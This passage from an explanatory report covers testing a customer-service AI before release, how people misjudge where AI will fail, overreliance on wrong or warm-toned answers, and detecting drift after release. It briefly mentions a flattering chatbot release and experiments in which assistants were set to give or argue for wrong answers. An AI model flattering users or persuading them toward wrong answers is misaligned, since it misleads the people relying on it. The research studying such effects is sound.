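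With a separate sample of 500 for each version, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. Even the smaller error gives a 95% range from about −0.5 to +4.5 points, so the company can't be sure that the new version is better. But before the release, its staff can read the 15 replies that got worse.

Replay works best for a single reply, because the customer in the recording cannot react to anything new. If the old version wrongly assumed that she meant her own phone, her next message might be "No, my daughter's." If the new version asks which phone she means, that message no longer fits. Li and colleagues could keep the users' messages fixed because their simulated users supplied largely the same facts whatever the model replied. A developer could instead have a simulated customer continue the conversation, but simulated patients in the medical trial predicted the behaviour of real ones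 poorly.

The company also has to restore the account data and policies as they were on the day of each conversation, and disconnect any tool that could issue the same refund twice. It still has to decide what counts as a good reply. If OpenAI had replayed old conversations in April 2025 and scored the replies by how much people liked them, the flattering version would probably have passed again.

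Before release, a company has no past conversations with its assistant to use as tests. The closest substitute is customers' messages to human staff, which contain real disputes in customers' own words. But people may write differently to a machine, and the company will have no records of long conversations in which a model loses track of a request until it has released an assistant.

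## Why do people expect AI to find easy what people find easy?

No test covers everything customers will ask, so somebody has to guess how the billing assistant will handle the rest. Suppose it resolves a disputed roaming bill that took an experienced employee most of a morning. The managers will probably conclude that it can also tell a customer when her next payment is due, even though they have never seen it answer that question. They would draw the same conclusion about an employee who had resolved the bill, and they would almost always be right.

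### Why the inference works for people

Hard tasks usually contain easier ones, and people tend to learn the easier ones first. An employee who can reconcile roaming charges has already read hundreds of ordinary bills. People also notice their weaknesses and work on them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D on a midterm and then works twice as hard. So a large gap in a competent adult's basic skills seldom lasts.

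*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few questions are enough to test a person. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways, and each misunderstanding produces consistent errors. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two examples expose the mistake.

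An interpretation of a concept is a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if any f in H that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. A person who answers every question in S correctly has therefore understood the concept. Correct answers don't guarantee understanding in a language model whose interpretation lies outside H, because it can agree with f* on all of S and be wrong elsewhere.

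Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025 could use the concepts they could define, drawing 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, however, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example of the concept and about 27% of the yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then chose words that did not rhyme. These error rates can't be applied to current models, but they show that a correct definition can be weak evidence that a model is able to use a concept, even though it is good evidence that a student can.

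### The ability model

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) models how people infer ability from performance. An observer assumes that whoever does the tasks has a single level of ability, θ, and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. Designers of standardised tests make the same assumptions when they use item response theory to estimate a student's proficiency.

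To see the model at work, suppose an observer thinks that high and low ability are equally likely, with these chances of success:

| | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 80% | 95% |
| Low ability | 20% | 60% |

Before seeing any results, she expects a success rate on the easy task of

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%.

She then sees one success on the hard task. By Bayes' rule, the probability of high ability becomes

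(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%,

and her expectation for the easy task rises to

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

A failure on the easy task would have changed her expectations more. Someone with high ability fails that task 5% of the time, compared with 40% for someone with low ability, so the probability of high ability would drop from 50% to 11%. The success rate she expects on the hard task would fall from 50% to 27%, compared with 32% after a failure on the hard task itself.

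Now suppose that AI systems that do well on the hard task are no more likely than others to do well on the easy one. After a success on the hard task, this system is still equally likely to get 95% or 60% of easy tasks right, so the expected rate is still 77.5%. The observer who now expects 88% has become more confident without learning anything about easy tasks. She expects 120 errors in 1,000 easy requests but will get 225 on average.

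Complete independence is an extreme case. A system might instead have the same success rate on every task, and the observer might think that rate is equally likely to be 90% or 65%. One success would then raise the success rate she expects from 77.5% to 79.5%, whether the task was hard or easy for people. Dreyfuss and Raux compare people's actual beliefs with a benchmark like this, in which people may learn from success and failure but ignore how hard a person would find the task.

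They call the departure from that benchmark human projection, which is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI system. In their formula,

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI,

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

### What people predicted about ChatGPT

To measure λ's effects, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people only weakly predicted their difficulty for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave every problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, against 67% for people, but it missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly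 every adult could solve.

Next, 911 people each predicted how ChatGPT had done on ten of the problems, and 222 others predicted how a randomly chosen person had done. The researchers paid for accurate predictions and never mentioned difficulty. On average, people expected ChatGPT to succeed 80% of the time, which was almost exactly right. But they overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they expected about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they expected 65%.

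The slope was about half as steep for ChatGPT as for people. Participants may have projected only partly, or they may have thought a machine would be better at mathematics. The second explanation has some support, because the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people showed nearly the same slope as those predicting ChatGPT.

Participants also saw one of ChatGPT's results and revised their prediction for another problem. A success on a problem that most adults got wrong raised their estimate by roughly 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. But the problem they were predicting was always hard, so success on a hard problem may have seemed more relevant just because the two problems were similar. The result for failures is better evidence of projection, because the less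 similar problem had the larger effect. This part of the experiment did not directly test the managers' inference that a system that succeeds at a hard task will also succeed at an easy one.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its flat pattern of errors on school mathematics is not evidence of how a current model would do. The experiment is mainly evidence about people, whose expectations may also have changed, since most participants in 2023 had little experience of such systems.

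### The jagged frontier

This unevenness is usually called the "jagged frontier", a term from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. They call the boundary of what AI can do jagged because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. In their experiment, they gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without.

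Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) summarises the results. On an assignment about developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required combining a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Consultants got it right 84.5% of the time without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clues in the interviews, and consultants tended to accept its wrong conclusion.

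The consultants were experienced and the work was familiar, but their sense of what a colleague would find difficult didn't help them spot GPT-4's error. The experiment doesn't isolate projection as the cause, because consultants might also have accepted the answer to save time or because it was well written. It also used a task chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so it can't show how often such tasks come up in a consultant's week.

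Gans (2026) adds in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that a system that performs well on average can still be hard to use well when users can't tell how reliable it is on a particular request. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines using language models in place of people in experiments, warns that when a model's answers resemble people's on one task, researchers may expect the same on related tasks.

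### Inferences across many subjects

School mathematics is narrow enough for a single scale of difficulty to make sense. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covers a much wider range, with 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, literature and logic. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate.

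For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to the first did not change people's beliefs about how it would do on the second. People who see a model get a question about a television comedy right do not conclude that it can do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds and collected more of those. According to a model of the participants' judgements, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing a belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. In one pair, a correct answer to a basic question about colour had little effect on beliefs about a chemistry problem, while a wrong answer made people doubt that the model could solve it. The ability model predicts this pattern within a field. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics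 but largely separate from ability in literature.

These inferences can make a more capable model perform worse in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who tries both may give the first only arithmetic and trust the second with all three subjects. If she asks the second model equal numbers of questions on each subject, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first answers all its arithmetic questions correctly.

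People who saw Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answer an economics question about income and saving became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by how well people's beliefs matched the models' actual answers. If b is a person's belief that the model will be right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question contributes

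y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

The weight α sets the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. A user with a given α relies on the model only when her confidence exceeds α / (1 + α). With α = 1, that threshold is 50%, and GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569), while Alpaca, a small early model, had the worst (0.466). With α = 99, the threshold is 99%, and Alpaca had the best score (0.392) while GPT-4 had the worst (0.379).

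Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. GPT-4 does score worse than Alpaca when mistakes are weighted heavily, but only very slightly. With that weighting, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it gets wrong, and roughly equals one minus people's average confidence that it would get them right. That confidence was about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. The estimates come from 500 pairs of questions per model and use a program's predictions of what people would believe, so a one-point difference is weak evidence that GPT-4 misled people more. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that people were no better at recognising which questions GPT-4 would miss, even though it was far more capable than Alpaca.

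### Whether experience corrects the mistake

Most of these participants saw only one result, but Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection can persist even in a company that sees thousands. A company that fully projects human difficulty might at first give AI only the hard tasks, where it beats people. The company concludes that AI is more able than people and must also be better at the easy tasks, so it hands those over too. AI does worse than people on the easy tasks, but if its advantage on the hard ones is large enough, the single level of ability that best fits all the results is still above the human level, and the company keeps using AI for both. In the model, using AI for only one kind of task is never stable, even when it would be most profitable. Not using AI at all is always stable, because a company that never tries it gets no results that could correct its pessimism.

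They tested this with a game of 60 rounds. In each round, a participant gave a mathematics problem to either a person or an AI and learned whether that choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. The expected results were:

| Final choice | Expected number right out of 20 |
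|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |

One group met an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers as if at a keyboard. The other group met the same AI as a "black box", with no name or human features. After 60 rounds, 34% of the Morgan group gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best choice was also less common with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

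These percentages come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, fewer people fully adopted the AI with the black box, but no more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so for the second sample they labelled the two kinds of problem "grade school" and "high school". The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which by itself would discourage full adoption, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for those expectations. Stronger evidence is that, among participants who saw the black box, final beliefs about easy problems were unrelated to final beliefs about hard ones, as they should be if people have stopped projecting.

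### Odd errors and reasonable ones

An error can also look strange even when the task isn't especially easy. Dreyfuss and Raux studied such errors in Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a collection of answers that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else.

Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is useless to her, but a person might have misheard the question that way. An answer about brands of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but one misunderstanding much less reasonable.

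Next, 905 parents and expectant parents saw the chatbot, Dewey, give three good answers followed by two bad ones. The bad answers were reasonable errors for half the participants and odd errors for the other half. Odd errors reduced people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable errors did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen odd errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, about six people (1.3%) in the odd-error group and fifteen (3.3%) in the other group used Dewey, so there is little evidence about real use.

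The chatbot, Dewey, was the same in both groups, and most of its answers were useful. A human adviser who gave the answer about baby food would seem not to have been listening, but Dewey gave it because its measure of similarity between texts had picked the wrong entry. The same fault could just as easily have produced an error that looked reasonable.

### An experiment that found little effect

If errors on easy tasks damage trust more than errors on hard ones, people should be less willing to use a system after seeing it fail at an easy task than at a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and found no significant difference.

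Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, the simplest with three boxes and the most complex with seven. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. The rules made it in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

More errors lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams mattered less. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). People's general expectations of AI fell somewhat more after errors on easy diagrams, but that result was only just significant in a one-sided test. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, people who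 rarely read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

Task difficulty may still matter despite this result. Given the reported standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from one cent in the opposite direction to three cents in the expected one. Difficulty could therefore matter as much as two extra errors, which lowered bids by two or three cents. The tasks also differed only mildly in difficulty. A diagram with three boxes is easier than one with seven, but Dreyfuss and Raux tested a much wider gap, comparing problems that fewer than one adult in ten got wrong with problems that about eight in ten got wrong.

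Anthis and colleagues found an effect on expectations but not on bids, so a difference between beliefs and actions could explain part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of the disagreement, because the parents who saw odd errors also acted differently.

Anthis and colleagues propose another explanation, based on how well a pattern of errors fits what the user already expects ("alignment") and how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do ("clarity"). A pocket calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, but everyone knows what they are and relies on it without hesitation. In the diagram experiment, participants didn't expect errors on easy tasks, but the pattern was easy to learn because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, which grouped the errors at one end. A participant who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less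 for those and more for complex ones, leaving her average bid about the same.

The parents had no such pattern to learn. They saw two errors on unrelated subjects and could not tell which question would cause the next one. The delegation game had a pattern, but participants saw only one result at a time, and many still delegated everything to the AI after 60 rounds. Anthis and colleagues expect errors with no visible pattern to discourage use more than errors with an unexpected pattern, but have not yet tested this. A proper test would separately vary how visible the pattern is and how unexpected it is.

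If they are right, a billing assistant is a difficult case because its errors can follow a pattern that its users can't see. In the arithmetic tests by Kim and colleagues, one particular fraction caused most of a model's mistakes on a problem, and no ordinary user would have guessed which.

### Overuse and underuse

The same assumption can make people trust a system too much or too little, depending on what they see first. If the billing assistant solves the roaming dispute in front of the managers, they may let it answer simple questions about payment dates without any checks. If it gets a payment date wrong in the same meeting, they may cancel the project, although it could have saved their staff hours on roaming disputes. In the delegation game, giving everything to people produced 4.3 fewer correct answers out of 20 than the best choice, while giving everything to the AI produced only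 1.2 fewer. With other success rates, or more serious consequences for an error, overuse would be the worse mistake.

A company can also make both mistakes in turn. In an extension of their model, Dreyfuss and Raux let the AI improve over time. A company that assumes tasks are as hard for AI as they are for people adopts it too late, because it treats the AI's failures on easy tasks as strong evidence against it. Once the AI seems better overall, the company switches to it completely, even for tasks that people still do better.

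Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. A user who knows almost nothing about how a system works has to start from some assumption, and it is reasonable to assume that the system will perform as a person would. The alternative is to learn about each kind of task separately, which is slow. If the managers divided their twenty questions evenly among ten kinds of request, they would see only two answers of each kind, and would learn little from the meeting if they refused to generalise. Projection is useful to the extent that the system does better on tasks people find easier, and the company can check this by testing some questions that seem too easy to be worth asking.

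## When do users accept an answer that is wrong?

The managers decide which requests the billing assistant may handle, but each customer decides what to do with its answer. Suppose it tells a customer that she has 60 days to claim a refund, when the limit is now 30. She may find the assistant almost human and say that she trusts it, but she loses the refund only if she acts on the answer and claims too late.

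Research on chatbots often conflates trust with overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude and overreliance as a behaviour, such as accepting a wrong output. A customer in a hurry, for example, may act on an answer she doesn't much trust. Research also often conflates seeing a human-like mind in a system with designing the system to look human, for instance by giving it a name or a face. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. People can see a human-like mind in a system without much help from designers. The "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot, is the tendency to read more understanding into a program than its workings justify.

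### Friendliness and competence

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) measured how human a chatbot seemed and how much people said they trusted it, but not whether they acted on its answers. The 115 participants, mostly of student age, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale changed between the lowest and highest level of each trait.

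| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 | No significant effect |

A chatbot's apparent competence raised trust almost four times as much as its warmth did, without making it seem more human. A fluent wrong answer can also appear competent, so users may trust it too. Participants in the study saw every combination of competence and warmth levels and could compare them, whereas a customer usually sees only one.

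In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured what people did with a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. The chatbot was neutral with some participants, while with others it opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. All participants could search the web.

The odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.03). The odds of agreeing with a right answer also nearly doubled, though that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong, although Yazan and colleagues conclude that it matters most when the chatbot is wrong. Warmth had no clear effect on accuracy. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who followed the warm chatbot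 to a wrong answer might otherwise have picked a different wrong one.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed science and logic questions with an adviser. In one of the four experiments, they accepted a language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, so the model's arguments may just have been better.

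### Stated uncertainty

The assistant could warn the customer by saying that it isn't sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases: 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". When the answer opened with "I would answer it's", which makes no claim of certainty, people still relied on it 68% of the time.

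Expressing milder doubt may not warn users. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a newer test by Xu and colleagues in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. The test measured trust rather than whether people acted on the answers, but "I'm fairly sure" could make a wrong refund deadline more believable.

Even a strong warning is useful only if it appears mainly on wrong answers. In an invented example, the assistant gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and customers accept 90% of confident answers but only 10% of hedged ones.

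| Which answers carry a hedge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 81 |
| All | 1 | 9 |
| 8 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones | 2.6 | 73.8 |

Hedging every answer prevents most of the harm but also removes nearly all of the benefit. The result in the last row is possible only if the model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, and the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested had improved unevenly at this.

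A 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues tested how an AI's expressions of uncertainty affected people answering medical questions, who could also search elsewhere. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, searching made people less likely to agree blindly with the AI and improved their accuracy, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

The assistant could also decline to answer, but in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024, models adapted to follow instructions did so less often than earlier ones. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro still describe models as "notoriously reluctant to admit uncertainty" in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), but the work they cite is from 2024 and 2025. They also asked GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash about small visual details in films. The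 models often answered correctly, but all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in a lesser-known film. This check is too small to show how often current models decline when they should.

### Taking the answer as one's own

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested people on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

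In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% of the puzzles it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% of those it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

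The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people find tempting anyway, and people working alone missed more than half of the puzzles. The 14-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm. The experiment also didn't record how carefully people checked the explanation, so it can't distinguish someone who checked it and found it convincing from someone who just copied the answer.

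Access to the assistant raised people's confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, and confidence did not fall significantly among those who received more wrong advice. People whose general trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong answers.

People still did better on average with the assistant. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they would solve (71.0 + 31.5) / 2 = 51% of the puzzles, about five percentage points more than without it. If they behaved the same way with any assistant, they would benefit from one that was right more than about 36% of the time. A customer who accepts the billing assistant's answers without checking may therefore have a habit that is sensible in general, even though it leads her to accept a wrong answer this time.

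Marcoccia and colleagues studied a different effect, in which people stop admitting that they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about films and could decline to answer any of them. The AI's advice was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a later experiment, AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The AI reduced declining just as much when its advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

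Participants had no way of knowing how bad this assistant was, and newer models would have answered most of the questions better, so the experiments don't show that people were foolish to consult it. They do suggest that having an answer can stop people from checking elsewhere, which an accuracy test would not measure. Without the assistant, a customer unsure about her refund might have phoned the company, but with an answer on the screen she no longer thinks she needs to.

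### Errors that repeat

A customer who doubts an answer can ask again or consult another source. This works well against random errors but poorly against systematic ones, which recur whenever the same kind of input appears.

Suppose three checkers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

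If one shared flaw causes all their errors, they are wrong together 10% of the time, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

Independent checkers also disagree in 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27% of cases, which warns the user that something is wrong. When all three agree, the chance that they are wrong is only

0.1³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.14%.

Checkers that share a flaw always agree, and their answer is wrong 10% of the time. A user who treats their agreement as independent confirmation underestimates the risk of error by a factor of about 70.

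The same calculation applies to asking one assistant three times. People notice when its answers change. In the first part of Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they took contradictions as a sign that it was unreliable. A systematic error produces no contradictions, so a customer who asks again gets the same wrong deadline. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra failed mostly on the same few prompts every time.

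Switching to another source helps only if the new source doesn't share the error. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which common web sources are misleading. One question was which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but many sources give Asian elephants because a later study of elephants became more famous. Participants' most common reason for choosing an answer was that several sources agreed, but on a question like this they could find the same mistake in more than one source.

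Yazan and colleagues' own analysis gives little support for their suggestion to check a chatbot against other AI tools. Participants who consulted more of these tools were more accurate, but a participant was no more likely to get a question right when she consulted more AI sources than usual. People who check more may therefore be more accurate for other reasons.

Jones and colleagues tested whether people notice when an adviser is repeatedly wrong. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions and then reconsidered five of them with advice from an AI. For each student, the AI was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all four. The student had originally answered the fifth question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line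 hint. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many accepted the final wrong answer.

| Form of advice | Correct answers shown? | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make people significantly less willing to accept a fifth. In an earlier experiment without feedback, acceptance began high and stayed there. These experiments show that repeated errors failed to reduce trust, but they don't show that repetition increased it, though a user could easily take a long run of confident, consistent answers as a sign of accuracy. The AI made a different error each time, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a customer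 hears the same wrong deadline three times.

Unlike an ordinary assistant, the AI in the conversations had instructions to persuade, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be for a billing service. The hints contained no argument, but they also lost influence after repeated errors only when people saw the correct answers.

Feedback confirming that the AI had been right made students more likely to accept its later mistakes. After four confirmed successes, the AI persuaded 67% of students to abandon a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had seen no confirmation. With roughly 50 students in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When a refund policy changes, a billing assistant that customers have found reliable for a year may mislead more of them than a new assistant would.

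People resist wrong answers better when they know something about the subject. In the first two experiments, the opening conversation was about a question the student felt very confident about. When the AI disagreed, it persuaded the student over 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On questions where students were least confident, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. Customers usually ask about things they don't know, so they probably have little confidence in their own answers to most billing questions.

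### What helps people reject wrong answers

A good remedy makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject right ones. In their main experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult questions with prepared answers attributed to a fictional model. They varied whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources. The table compares their results with those of two other experiments.

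| Change | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an explanation | People relied on them more | People relied on them more |
| Adding links to sources | People relied on them less | People relied on them more, but the gain was smaller than with an explanation |
| Paying for accuracy and giving feedback (Shaw and Nave) | People rejected 42% instead of 20% | People followed 92% instead of 88% |
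| Using a neutral tone instead of a warm one (Yazan and colleagues) | Odds of agreement about halved | Odds of agreement about halved, possibly by chance |

Explanations made wrong answers more convincing, even though they gave readers something to check. But people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did this, and the researchers had not deliberately introduced the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

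Links to sources did better, but people have to open them. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot gave links with its answers, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Checking was mostly habitual. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. Participants were not detectably more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

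Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback in a third experiment with 450 people. Those in the rewarded group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When the assistant was wrong, they solved 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 30.7% in the control group. But payment and feedback also raised accuracy without the assistant, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so wrong advice still lowered the rewarded group's accuracy by about 19 percentage points. Much of the improvement may have come from people working harder on every puzzle.

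Payment alone seems to have less effect. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and in one experiment reminded them of this before every question. People with AI declined to answer 8% of questions, up from 2%, and got 16% right, up from 11%. Under the same rules, people without AI declined to answer 41% of questions.

A general warning isn't enough either. In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. About nine in ten students who got no feedback still accepted the adviser's answer to the last question, regardless of its record.

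The warmth test isn't the only support for presenting an AI plainly. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation game, fewer people handed every task to an AI when it had no name or human features. The billing company could easily adopt a neutral tone, but this seems to reduce agreement with right answers as well as wrong ones, so the company shouldn't expect it to help customers tell them apart.

Distrust can also make users less accurate. When participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues thought a question was hard for the chatbot, they rejected more of its wrong answers but accepted far fewer of its right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall. That chatbot was wrong half the time. If the billing assistant is right 95% of the time, a customer who rejects its answers at random will, on average, reject 19 right ones for every wrong one.

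When a customer asks about a refund deadline, the company could show the relevant sentence of the current policy beside the answer, so that she doesn't have to open a link. This wouldn't help with a miscalculated roaming charge, which she has no easy way to check. A customer who is given the wrong deadline also doesn't get the prompt feedback that helped people in the experiments, because she learns the true deadline only when the company rejects her claim. The company could write to everyone who received the wrong deadline, but it would first have to discover the error.

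## How can operators detect drift after release?

Suppose the phone company cuts its refund period to 30 days but leaves the old policy in the document store. The billing assistant still quotes 60 days, and no software reports a fault. The company can look for signs of trouble in the messages customers send (inputs), the assistant's replies (outputs), and what happens to customers afterwards (outcomes).

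| What the company watches | What a change can reveal | When the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the topic, language and length of messages | New customers or new kinds of request | Within hours |
| Outputs, such as the causes the assistant gives for a high bill, or how often it hands over to staff | A changed model, prompt or document store, or a normal response to new requests | Within hours |
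| Outcomes, such as rejected refund claims, repeat calls and corrected bills | Wrong answers | Often after weeks or months |

The evidence operators get first is the least useful for finding errors. In the refund case, the messages and replies look the same as before, and the first bad outcome appears when the company rejects a claim a customer made on day 45. Pan and colleagues describe insurance agents whose developers get feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. An operator who can't wait that long has to grade some of the conversations.

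### A classifier as a drift test

To find out whether customers' messages have changed, the company can test whether a program can tell this month's messages from last month's:

1. Draw 1,000 messages at random from each month, and remove dates and anything else that gives the month away.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each message into a list of numbers.
3. Set aside half of each month's messages. Train a classifier on the other half to predict which month a message came from.
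4. Run the classifier on the 1,000 messages that played no part in its training.

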